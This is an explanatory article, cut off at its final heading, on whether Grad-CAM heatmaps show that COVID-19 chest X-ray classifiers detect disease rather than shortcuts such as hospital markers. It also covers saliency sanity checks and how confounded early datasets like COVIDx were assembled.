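# Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence for COVID-19 chest imaging models

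## How a chest X-ray classifier and its heatmap are made

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a score for each of several diagnoses. In 2020 and 2021, hundreds of papers reported networks that detect COVID-19 in X-rays or CT scans, and many included heatmaps beside their accuracy figures. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image most influenced a network's output. A common method for making heatmaps is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for everyday photographs of things like cats and dogs. If a network's heatmap highlights the lungs, is that evidence that the network detects COVID-19?

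### COVID-19 on X-ray and CT

Healthy lung is mostly air and looks dark on an X-ray. Pneumonia fills parts of it with fluid and inflamed tissue, which look pale. Vespro, Andrisani and colleagues (2020), in *Chest X-ray findings in a large cohort of 1117 patients*, studied infected patients at four hospitals in Lombardy and sorted the pale areas on their X-rays into three standard patterns. Ground-glass opacity is a haze that blurs the lung's blood vessels without hiding them. Consolidation is denser and hides them. A reticular pattern is a net of fine lines. Among the 940 patients whose first X-ray was abnormal, 66.1% had ground-glass opacity, 45.3% a reticular pattern and 23.8% consolidation, and some had more than one pattern. The changes affected both lungs in 73.9% and tended to lie near the outer edge, in the middle and lower zones. Consolidation became more common as the illness went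 on, rising from 26% to 53.4% among the 382 patients who had a second X-ray, usually a few days later.

A CT scan shows the chest in cross-sections, so structures don't overlap. *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring* (Inui, Gonoi and colleagues, 2021) describes the typical CT finding as ground-glass opacity, a haze at the edges of both lungs, often in several rounded patches and sometimes crossed by fine lines that resemble crazy paving. *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia* notes that on an X-ray this haze may be too thin to show up, or may be hidden behind the diaphragm or the heart.

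Many infected people have no such signs. Inui and colleagues cite a study of 240 mildly ill patients in which X-rays detected 63.3% of cases in the first two days of symptoms and 83.9% after the ninth day. In another study, of 1,964 infected people with mild symptoms or none, 2.0% had an abnormal X-ray. Other lung infections also produce haze and consolidation. A reader who diagnoses COVID-19 only from the full textbook pattern will raise few false alarms but miss most cases. *A Characteristic Chest Radiographic Pattern in the Setting of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) reports that the pattern was present in 31 of 200 patients who tested positive and 6 of 176 who tested negative, which gives a sensitivity (the share of infected people whom a test flags) of 15.5% and a specificity (the share of uninfected people whom it clears) of 96.6%.

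Imaging attracted interest anyway because the laboratory test, RT-PCR, was scarce and slow. RT-PCR looks for the virus's genetic material in a swab. In early 2020, hospitals in Hubei, the Chinese province around Wuhan, had too few kits and too little laboratory capacity. *The comparison of epidemiological characteristics between confirmed and clinically diagnosed cases* describes patients whom hospitals could not admit in time because of these shortages. The province then began counting people with pneumonia on chest imaging as cases even without a positive swab. Xinhua, in *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020), put the new cases for 12 February at 14,840, of which 13,332 were clinical diagnoses. The rule lasted one week, according to *Disease burden and clinical severity of the first pandemic wave of COVID-19*. Doctors in northern Italy used CT to sort patients while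 waiting for swab results, and doctors in Brazil used X-rays when CT scanners also ran short, according to Straub, Estrada Lobato and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics* (2024).

Early studies from China also suggested that CT was the more sensitive test. One study of 1,014 patients put sensitivity at 97% for CT and 88% for RT-PCR. Inui and colleagues note that patients in the early literature were disproportionately severe hospital cases, and that papers often failed to define a positive scan. Cochrane's later review of pooled evidence, *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?*, gave lower figures. In people with suspected infection, CT had 86.9% sensitivity and 78.3% specificity, and X-ray had 73.1% and 73.3%. About half of the underlying studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. The World Health Organization's *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19*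 (2020) had already advised against diagnostic imaging where RT-PCR gave timely results. It suggested imaging where the test was unavailable, delayed, or negative but doctors still strongly suspected COVID-19.

That left a role for X-rays, but there were too few radiologists to read them. In *Automated Detection of COVID-19 Cases Using Deep Neural Networks with X-ray Images*, Ozturk, Talo and colleagues (2020) cited the lack of test kits and specialists as reasons to automate the reading.

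### Adapting a pretrained network

Nearly all of these classifiers were convolutional neural networks. Such a network slides filters, which are small grids of numbers, across the image. At each position it multiplies a filter's numbers by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image locally resembles the filter's pattern. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's feature maps. Early filters typically respond to edges and later ones to larger and more complicated arrangements. The network shrinks the maps along the way, and the last convolutional layer often produces hundreds of small ones. The final layers combine their values into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

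Training determines the numbers in the filters. For each training image, the computer calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The computer then changes every adjustable number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

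A large network has millions of adjustable numbers, and in early 2020 researchers had at most a few hundred COVID-19 X-rays. They therefore usually used transfer learning, which starts from a network already trained on another task, most often classifying images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. Okolo, Katsigiannis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection*, adapted eleven ImageNet networks. Umair, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of COVID-19 Using Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM Visualization*, describe the procedure in detail for four. They shrank every X-ray to 224×224 pixels and froze all but the last two layers of the pretrained network, so most of its filters stayed as they were after ImageNet training. They added new layers of 4,096, 1,024 and finally 2 units, one for COVID-19 and one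 for normal. Then they trained the unfrozen layers on 3,544 X-rays, rotating, flipping and rescaling the images to add variety.

Each label applies to the whole image, so the loss falls whenever the network uses any feature that separates the two classes, whether or not that feature is in the lungs. The feature may be a sign of the disease, such as ground-glass opacity. It may also be a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, such as the text marker that one hospital places in the corner of its X-rays. Shortcuts are a particular danger when the classes come from different sources. Ozturk and colleagues, for example, took their COVID-19 images from one public collection and all their other images from another. Okolo and colleagues warned that COVID-19 datasets typically merge several older ones, and that a network may therefore learn the peculiarities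 of a dataset better than those of the disease.

### Measuring performance

The simplest measure, accuracy, is the share of images that a network classifies correctly. It depends heavily on the mix of classes. For example, Ozturk and colleagues' network, DarkCovidNet, had to distinguish 125 COVID-19 images from 500 with no findings. A program that always answered "no findings" would have scored 80%.

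For this reason many papers report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three infected patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two uninfected patients score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. The infected patient scores higher in five of them (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Changing the ratio of infected to uninfected patients does not in itself change the AUC. But the AUC measures only how well the scores rank the cases, so a model can get a high AUC by using text markers rather than signs of lung disease.

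The choice of test images therefore matters more than the choice of reported measure. Internal validation tests the network on held-out images from the same sources as the training images. Ozturk and colleagues did this by five-fold cross-validation. They split their images into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until each part had served as the test. This procedure does not expose a shortcut, because the held-out images carry the same markers as the rest. External validation uses images from sources not used in training. Umair and colleagues did both, with 2,170 held-out images from the public collection on which they had trained and 450 from a hospital in Pakistan. Okolo and colleagues also ran their best network on a separate dataset, for the reason given in their warning. A drop in performance on outside images is a sign that the network relied on something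 specific to its training sources. The absence of a drop is reassuring only if the outside set does not repeat the original fault, for instance by drawing its sick and healthy patients from different hospitals.

DarkCovidNet's internal accuracy was 98.08% when it separated COVID-19 X-rays from images with no findings. Accuracy fell to 87.02% when Ozturk and colleagues added other pneumonias as a third class. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography in high COVID-19 prevalence setting*, an expert radiologist read the X-rays of 680 emergency patients, all with suspected COVID-19, and was right in 79.3% of cases. The network's easier task may explain much of the gap between its 98.08% and the radiologist's result, and a shortcut could explain some of it too. We cannot tell these explanations apart from accuracy alone, so a heatmap looks useful.

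### Grad-CAM step by step

Grad-CAM needs a trained network, one image and one class, such as COVID-19. The network's score for that class before softmax is y, and A^k is the k-th feature map in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. Each map is a grid, and A^k_ij is its value in row i and column j.

The first step is to find out how much each feature map matters to the score. For every cell, the computer works out the derivative ∂y/∂A^k_ij, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. It then averages the derivatives over the Z cells of the map, to give a single weight:

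α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

A positive weight means that, on average, more of this feature raises the COVID-19 score, and a negative weight means that more of it lowers the score. Next, Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

For example, a network might have two feature maps of 2×2 cells. The first, A¹, has a weight of 0.5, with a 4 in the top left cell and zeros elsewhere. The second, A², has a weight of −0.3, with a 2 in the bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere.

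| Cell | A¹ | A² | 0.5 × A¹ − 0.3 × A² | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The bottom right cell held evidence against COVID-19, but on the finished map it looks the same as the two cells that held no evidence either way. Selvaraju and colleagues used ReLU because they wanted to show only the regions that support the class, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well. They also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the derivatives, which in this example would give 0.6 in the bottom right cell and zero everywhere else. The standard map alone doesn't show whether the network also detected evidence against the diagnosis.

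Averaging the derivatives also loses information. Suppose the four derivatives behind the weight of 0.5 were 0 in the top left cell, 1 in each of the next two and 0 in the last. The average would still be 0.5 and the map would be unchanged, but the derivative in its one bright cell would be 0, so a small change there would not have moved the score. Some networks avoid this problem by averaging each final feature map before scoring it, which makes the derivative the same in every cell. DarkCovidNet has the problem because its last layer gives each cell of the final maps its own weight.

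To turn the grid into a picture, software first enlarges it to the size of the X-ray, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in each new pixel with a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells. It then colours the result, normally after dividing every value by the map's maximum. In the scheme that Umair and colleagues used, low values are blue, middling ones green and yellow, and high ones red. The top left cell of the example, with a value of 2, would be red, and it would still be red if every value in the map were a hundred times smaller. Any map with at least one positive cell has a red area, even when the network gives COVID-19 a very low score, so the strength of the colour cannot be compared between patients' maps.

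The smooth edges also suggest more precision than the method has. DarkCovidNet's first layer works at 256×256 pixels and its last convolutional layers at 13×13. Ozturk and colleagues do not state which layer their heatmaps come from, but if it is one of the 13×13 layers, the whole overlay is enlarged from a grid of 169 numbers. Each cell in that grid is about 20 pixels wide, or roughly 3 centimetres on an X-ray 40 centimetres across. Each number also depends on an area of the image well beyond its own cell, because every layer of filters widens the region that feeds into the next.

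Even a sharp heatmap would show only where the network found something that raised the score, not what feature it used there. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this limit for photographs, where Grad-CAM easily located a cat but the coarse map left unclear why the network had classified it as a "tiger cat". On a chest X-ray, one would expect red over the lower lungs if the network responded to ground-glass opacity, but also if it responded to a particular machine's contrast setting, which alters the lungs along with the rest of the image.

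### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how closely a heatmap reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how right it looks to a human expert. A heatmap can have either quality without the other. If a network relies on a text marker, a faithful heatmap will highlight the marker and look wrong to a radiologist. An unfaithful method could highlight the lungs for the same network, and the radiologist would find the result plausible.

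Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness by covering patches of a photograph one at a time and recording how much the network's score changed. If Grad-CAM is faithful, the patches that change the score most should also be the brightest on its map. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between score change and brightness was 0.254, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This was higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 scored by the older methods in the comparison, but it is still a weak correlation, measured on photographs of ordinary objects. Later researchers tested heatmap methods on medical images.

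Showing heatmaps to a doctor tests whether they look plausible. Ozturk and colleagues gave DarkCovidNet's predictions and Grad-CAM maps to a radiologist, who judged that the network performed outstandingly on the two-class task and could locate the lesions. That opinion reflects how well the coloured areas match the places where a radiologist would look. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's other claim that a well-trained network may pick up points that the human eye misses, because a radiologist would have nothing to check the map against at those points.

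An implausible heatmap can be more informative than a plausible one. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same search engine but less well, at 82%, on a further test. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hair. The researchers counted and found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. The researchers suspected a shortcut because of the heatmap, but the evidence that the network had used one came from the count, the new training set and the second test.

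## Before 2020: warnings about hospital shortcuts and heatmaps

By January 2020, researchers had shown that networks trained on X-rays could learn to identify the hospital an image came from as well as the disease. They had also shown that some popular heatmap methods produced similar heatmaps regardless of what the network had learned. Both findings were available to anyone starting work on a COVID-19 classifier that month.

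### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia classifier trained at one hospital works at another. They used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient care network in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled with pneumonia was far higher at Mount Sinai (34.2%) than at the NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling was also more liberal, counting reports that only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

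The researchers trained an ImageNet-pretrained network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both together. They used the Indiana images only for external testing. The AUCs were as follows.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
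| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but those estimates are rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but on each hospital's images alone its AUC was within about 0.02 of that of the network trained only there. The pooled AUC is higher because roughly 73% of the pairs used to calculate it match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free patient from the NIH, based on the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates. A network that can tell the hospitals apart will rank nearly all of those pairs correctly without detecting any pneumonia. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that ignored the image and gave every patient their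 hospital's average pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUC of 0.861.

They then tested whether networks exploit such a difference. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUC was 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. When the imbalance was reversed, the internal AUC was 0.849 and the Indiana AUC was 0.683. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and labels, because the researchers deliberately changed the imbalance and the gap between internal and external results appeared with it.

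### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. Another network classified 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors. The researchers found out why only when they inspected the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a classifier built for one hospital could learn to use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

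The paper's heatmaps are for the network that identified the hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia. They are class activation maps, an earlier method related to Grad-CAM that takes its weights directly from the network's last layer. On individual X-rays, they highlighted the laterality marker, a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to show left or right. Hospitals use different tokens, so the token can be used to identify the hospital.

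But the images contained many clues besides the token. The maps had 7×7 cells, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The lowest count for any image was 21. To make the token stand out, the researchers had to subtract each map's average value, which removed the evidence spread across the rest of the picture. The outer ring of a 7×7 grid has only 24 cells, so on average at least 11 of the identifying cells were further in, over the chest. Each cell's value also depends on pixels outside its borders, so a nearby marker may have affected some of these inner cells. Zech and colleagues suggested that differences in image processing or compression could reveal the source, and such differences would affect the lungs as much as the corners.

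### Hip fractures and X-ray views

Some of the same researchers found a more extreme case in hip X-rays. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a network on 17,587 images and got an AUC of 0.78 for fracture. The scanner model could also be predicted from the images almost perfectly, and, less accurately, whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. To find out how much of the 0.78 came from this kind of information, they built test sets in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures. Matching on age and sex made little difference. Matching on all the patient variables, including recent falls and pain, lowered the AUC to 0.67. Also matching on hospital variables, such as the scanner and the priority of the order, lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

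But when Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of matched test on another group's hip fracture network, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. A matched test set could therefore help to show, without any heatmap, whether a high score rests on shortcuts.

For chest X-rays, one obvious variable to check was the view, meaning the direction in which the beam passes through the body. The beam usually passes from back to front when a patient can stand, and from front to back when a portable machine is used at the bedside, so sicker patients are more likely to have front-to-back images. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (January 2020) describes a way to train a pneumonia classifier so that its predictions do not depend on the view. The resulting network did better than a standard one on images from another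 hospital.

### Randomising the network

While these studies concerned what networks learn, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined whether heatmaps change when the network does, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The researchers had noticed that some heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any information about the network.

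One of their tests used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and after each step they redrew the heatmap and compared it with the original. If the map hardly changes while the network loses everything it has learned, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

In the other test, the researchers shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures. The researchers then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. For this test they used small networks and pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. As a medical example, they argued that if someone assigned diagnoses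 to CT scans at random and the explanation stayed the same, it never explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation test because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation traces a score back to individual pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, the signed values in these two methods' maps no longer correlated with the originals, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have taken the maps for real explanations.

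Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM would be expected to pass given its formula, because scrambling the layers above the last feature maps also scrambles the weights α_k. However, on one measure, the structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks. A method that passes may still be inaccurate, because passing shows only that its maps depend on the model. Suppose a faulty program drew every Grad-CAM map correctly and then shifted it five centimetres to the left. Its maps would change whenever the network changed, so it would pass, but every map would be wrong.

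The sanity checks also don't measure how good the network is. Grad-CAM could pass them as easily on a classifier that detects pneumonia from the laterality marker as on a sound one. Randomising the classifier's weights destroys what it learned about the marker, and shuffling the labels breaks the link between marker and diagnosis just as it breaks the link between lung opacity and diagnosis. An author could therefore cite the checks as a reason to choose Grad-CAM over Guided Grad-CAM, but not as evidence that a classifier had learned the disease. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) later recast the aim of the checks in causal terms and disputed the experiments behind them.

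### What people took a clean heatmap to mean

Medical papers of the time often treated heatmaps as a reason to trust a model. Pasa, Golkov and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Deep Network Architectures for Fast Chest X-Ray Tuberculosis Screening and Visualization*, trained a small network to detect tuberculosis and discussed a selection of its Grad-CAM maps from a radiologist's point of view. They argued that such maps could give clinicians an approximate visual diagnosis and that understanding them could help build trust among doctors. They also published randomly chosen maps of another kind, which is better practice than showing only hand-picked examples.

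Pasa and colleagues got their highest AUC, 0.925, by combining three image collections, from Maryland, Shenzhen and Belarus. All 304 patients in the Belarus collection had tuberculosis, compared with 394 of the 800 in the other two. A program that gave every Belarus image a high score and every other image the same low score would have an AUC of about 0.72. Pasa and colleagues expected the mixture of sources to make the network more robust, and it may have done, but it also meant the network could score better by recognising Belarus images. Most of the maps they discussed came from a network trained only on the Maryland images, so those maps could not show whether the network trained on all three collections used this shortcut.

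Heatmaps had by then exposed a real shortcut, the metal token. But a heatmap with no token and no bright corners would be strong evidence against a shortcut only if networks with shortcuts rarely produced such heatmaps. The figure of 35.7 cells out of 49 was already a reason to doubt that.

In 2019 another group of researchers tested the idea more directly. They trained networks using masks that marked the relevant part of each image, and penalised the networks for using anything outside it. One method, actdiff, discouraged the network's internal values from changing in response to anything outside the mask. The other, gradmask, discouraged high saliency there. If a misplaced heatmap is a good sign of a shortcut, training a network so that its heatmap moves to the right place should also improve its performance on new data.

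In artificial images, where the distracting feature sat apart from the real one, actdiff raised one network's AUC from 0.50 to 0.98. On real scans, where the task was to detect the liver in CT or part of the heart in MRI, actdiff moved saliency onto the correct anatomy in the same type of network but did not raise its AUC. Gradmask raised the AUC but moved the saliency less consistently.

In the experiment closest to the COVID-19 problem, networks had to detect emphysema, a disease that destroys the lungs' air sacs, in chest X-rays from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest, and in the test set 90% came from the NIH, so a network that relied on the hospital would be wrong most of the time. Ordinary training on this data gave an AUC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.70 for a network trained without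 any link between hospital and disease.

Actdiff brought the AUC back above 0.5, but its saliency maps showed strong attribution outside the lungs. Gradmask's maps placed more of the saliency on the lungs, but the network still scored below 0.5. The researchers concluded that each hospital's signature was probably present in almost every pixel, so no mask could remove it. In a later revision, they added X-rays in which the view was linked to the disease. On these, actdiff improved the AUC but made the attribution much worse. Across their real datasets, they found no positive correlation between a network's test AUC and how well its saliency overlapped with the region an expert had marked.

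## Early 2020: how the training images were collected

The first COVID-19 training sets linked source and disease even more tightly than the experiments by Zech and colleagues had. Researchers usually took their COVID-19 images from one place and all or nearly all of their other images from another, so a network could get almost every label right by recognising where an image came from. This problem, called confounding by source, arose because at the start of the pandemic there was no public collection of COVID-19 X-rays designed for training networks, and the first one to appear included very few healthy people.

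### Where the images came from

Joseph Paul Cohen, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, and colleagues began publishing a collection of COVID-19 chest images in mid-February 2020. Doctors were reluctant to share even anonymised images, and each hospital's ethics board had to approve requests for its X-rays, so the team gathered images that were already public. *COVID-19 Image Data Collection* (Cohen, Morrison and Dao, 2020) reported 123 frontal X-rays by 25 March. The team had copied these from journal articles, sometimes directly from the PDF, and from websites where doctors share cases, such as Radiopaedia, Figure 1 and the site of the Italian Society of Medical and Interventional Radiology (SIRM).

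By September the collection had 679 frontal X-rays of 412 people from 26 countries, and 468 of the images showed COVID-19. In a longer paper also called *COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that they had no control over how journals and websites processed the images. They believed that the signs of disease had survived, because otherwise the images would have been useless in a publication. But processing that preserves signs of disease can also add signs of where an image came from. The researchers also warned that doctors tend to publish clear or interesting cases, so the collection did not represent ordinary patients.

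*On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the public datasets that August. Only 20 of the about 650 images then in Cohen's collection had no findings, so anyone who wanted normal X-rays for comparison had to look elsewhere.

Many researchers used the NIH's collection, which Zech and colleagues had also used. It has about 120,000 X-rays of 30,000 patients, all from before the pandemic, with labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Its first version, ChestX-ray8, covered eight findings. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) used about 30,000 of these images for a pneumonia detection competition in 2018, and radiologists marked the areas of lung opacity on them.

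Another popular choice was the Kermany set, which contained more than 5,000 X-rays from a women's and children's hospital in Guangzhou. Two experts labelled each image as normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. All the patients were between one and five years old. In Cohen's collection, according to Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues, the youngest patient was 20 and the average age was 54.

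Ozturk and colleagues noticed this problem in a study by Narin and colleagues. The study compared 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 50 normal X-rays of children aged one to five, and reported 98% accuracy. A program that could only tell children from adults would probably do about as well. Systematic reviewers later found X-rays of the same children in many other COVID-19 papers. *Batch x-ray* (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with a similar mismatch, which combines normal X-rays from the RSNA with Kermany's pneumonia cases. The paper's keywords include "batch effect", a term for differences that come from how samples were collected.

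### DarkCovidNet and COVIDx

Ozturk and colleagues trained DarkCovidNet on 125 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 1,000 randomly chosen images from the NIH's ChestX-ray8, of which 500 had no findings and 500 showed pneumonia. They limited the number of NIH images to keep the classes from being too unequal in size, but this did not weaken the link between source and label. A program that could only recognise the source would separate COVID-19 from no findings with 100% accuracy. With pneumonia as a third class, it would still identify every COVID-19 image but would have to guess between the two NIH classes, so its accuracy would be about 56%.

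DarkCovidNet's errors on the three-class task partly fit this pattern. Across the five test folds, it classified only 2 of 1,011 NIH images as COVID-19, but it confused pneumonia with no findings 122 times. (Some images must have appeared in more than one fold, since there were only 1,000 NIH images.) A network that recognised the source would probably make errors like these, but so would one that had learned a real difference between COVID-19 and other pneumonias. Incorrect labels may also explain some of the 122 errors, because an earlier analysis found that many NIH labels could not be confirmed from the images.

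The network also misclassified 22 of 114 COVID-19 images, 19 as pneumonia and 3 as having no findings. The source of the images alone does not obviously explain why pneumonia was so much more common among these errors, so the network was probably also responding to some signs of lung disease.

Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) assembled a larger dataset, COVIDx, to train their network, COVID-Net. COVIDx has 13,975 images of 13,870 patients, drawn from five public repositories. Only 358 of the images, from 266 patients, show COVID-19.

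| Class | Patients | Where the images came from |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 266 | Cohen's collection, Figure 1, ActualMed (a Spanish set), COVID-19 Radiography Database |
| Other pneumonia | 5,538 | RSNA, Cohen's collection |
| No pneumonia | 8,066 | RSNA |

Only Cohen's collection supplied images of both COVID-19 and another class. Even in September 2020 it had only 211 frontal X-rays without a COVID-19 label, so the RSNA must have supplied well over 5,000 of the patients with other pneumonia. A program that answered "not COVID-19" for every RSNA image and "COVID-19" for everything else would be right at least 98% of the time.

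Wang and colleagues could have weakened this link slightly by including the ActualMed patients with no COVID-19 findings, which would have given the network some images from the same source with different labels. They used only the COVID-19 cases from that set.

### What differed between the sources

*Biases associated with database structure for COVID-19 detection in X-ray images* (Arias-Garzón, Tabares-Soto and colleagues, 2023) examined 19 datasets and described many differences that a network could use. The table combines these observations with those of Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues.

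| Difference | Example | Where it affects the image |
|---|---|---|
| Text markers | One machine prints R for the patient's right side, another prints D | Mostly outside the lungs |
| Arrows, letters and numbers | Authors add them to figures in articles | Anywhere, including over the lungs |
| Image borders | Journals and websites crop and zoom differently | At the edges, although zooming also changes the size of the lungs |
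| Compression and colour | Some of Cohen's images have a blue or yellow tint | Everywhere |
| Patient age | A child's X-ray often includes more of the body | Everywhere |
| Projection | The beam passes from front to back or from back to front | Everywhere |
| Tubes and cables | Intensive care patients have breathing tubes and heart monitors | Often across the chest |

Only the text markers and borders are mainly outside the lungs, where a red patch on a heatmap would look suspicious. Most of the other differences also alter how the lungs appear. JPEG compression, for example, divides the whole image into small blocks and discards fine detail in each one, which leaves traces over the lungs too.

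Arrows make heatmaps especially hard to interpret. Authors draw them to point at abnormalities, so they are often on or beside the diseased part of the lung. If a network used an arrow as a shortcut, a faithful heatmap would highlight almost the same place as if the network had detected the disease. One dataset, V7 Darwin, includes masks over arrows and medical devices that overlap the lungs so that researchers can exclude them.

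Projection could mislead a network in opposite directions, depending on the dataset. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues reported that COVID-19 findings were significantly more common in front-to-back images in two Spanish datasets, as one would expect if the sickest patients were X-rayed in bed. But of the 100 COVID-19 images in Cohen's collection in March 2020, 76 were back-to-front, while the children in Kermany's dataset all had front-to-back images. A network trained on these two sources could have learned to treat a back-to-front view as a sign of COVID-19, the reverse of the pattern in the Spanish datasets. By September, 277 of the 468 COVID-19 images in Cohen's collection were front-to-back, so networks trained on copies downloaded a few months apart may have learned different shortcuts.

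### Duplicates and merged datasets

Researchers also merged these collections and republished them under new names, which made it hard to tell whether two datasets were separate. *Can AI help in screening Viral and COVID-19 pneumonia?* (2020) describes how one team assembled the COVID-19 Radiography Database. The team took 134 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection, others from SIRM, 60 from 43 journal articles and 32 from Radiopaedia. The team looked for articles and cases that Cohen's collection did not yet include. The normal X-rays and those showing other viral pneumonias came from Kermany's collection of children's X-rays.

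Wang and colleagues then took COVID-19 images for COVIDx from both the Radiography Database and Cohen's collection, so an X-ray on the SIRM website could reach COVIDx by two routes. Wang and colleagues removed images with the same source address, but this would miss a case that a doctor had posted in two places, or one that the two collections described differently. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two COVIDx records with different patient numbers that both described a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1°C. The quoted clinical notes differed only in minor formatting.

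If one copy of an X-ray is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can classify the test image correctly by memorizing it. Several X-rays of the same patient can cause a similar problem, because they show the same anatomy. Researchers can avoid this by putting all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, but only if the dataset correctly links each image to its patient.

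Merging also makes external validation unreliable. If a team trains a network on Cohen's collection and ChestX-ray8, then tests it on COVIDx, most of the test images come from the collections used in training, because the RSNA images in COVIDx are from ChestX-ray8. The overlap is easy to miss because the test set has a different name and different authors. Later datasets combined collections that had already been merged. One of the largest, COVID-QU, includes Cohen's collection both directly and through the Radiography Database, along with the RSNA and Kermany images. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a more recent review, still warns about poorly documented "remix" datasets and about classes drawn from different sources.

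### Why internal validation cannot detect the problem

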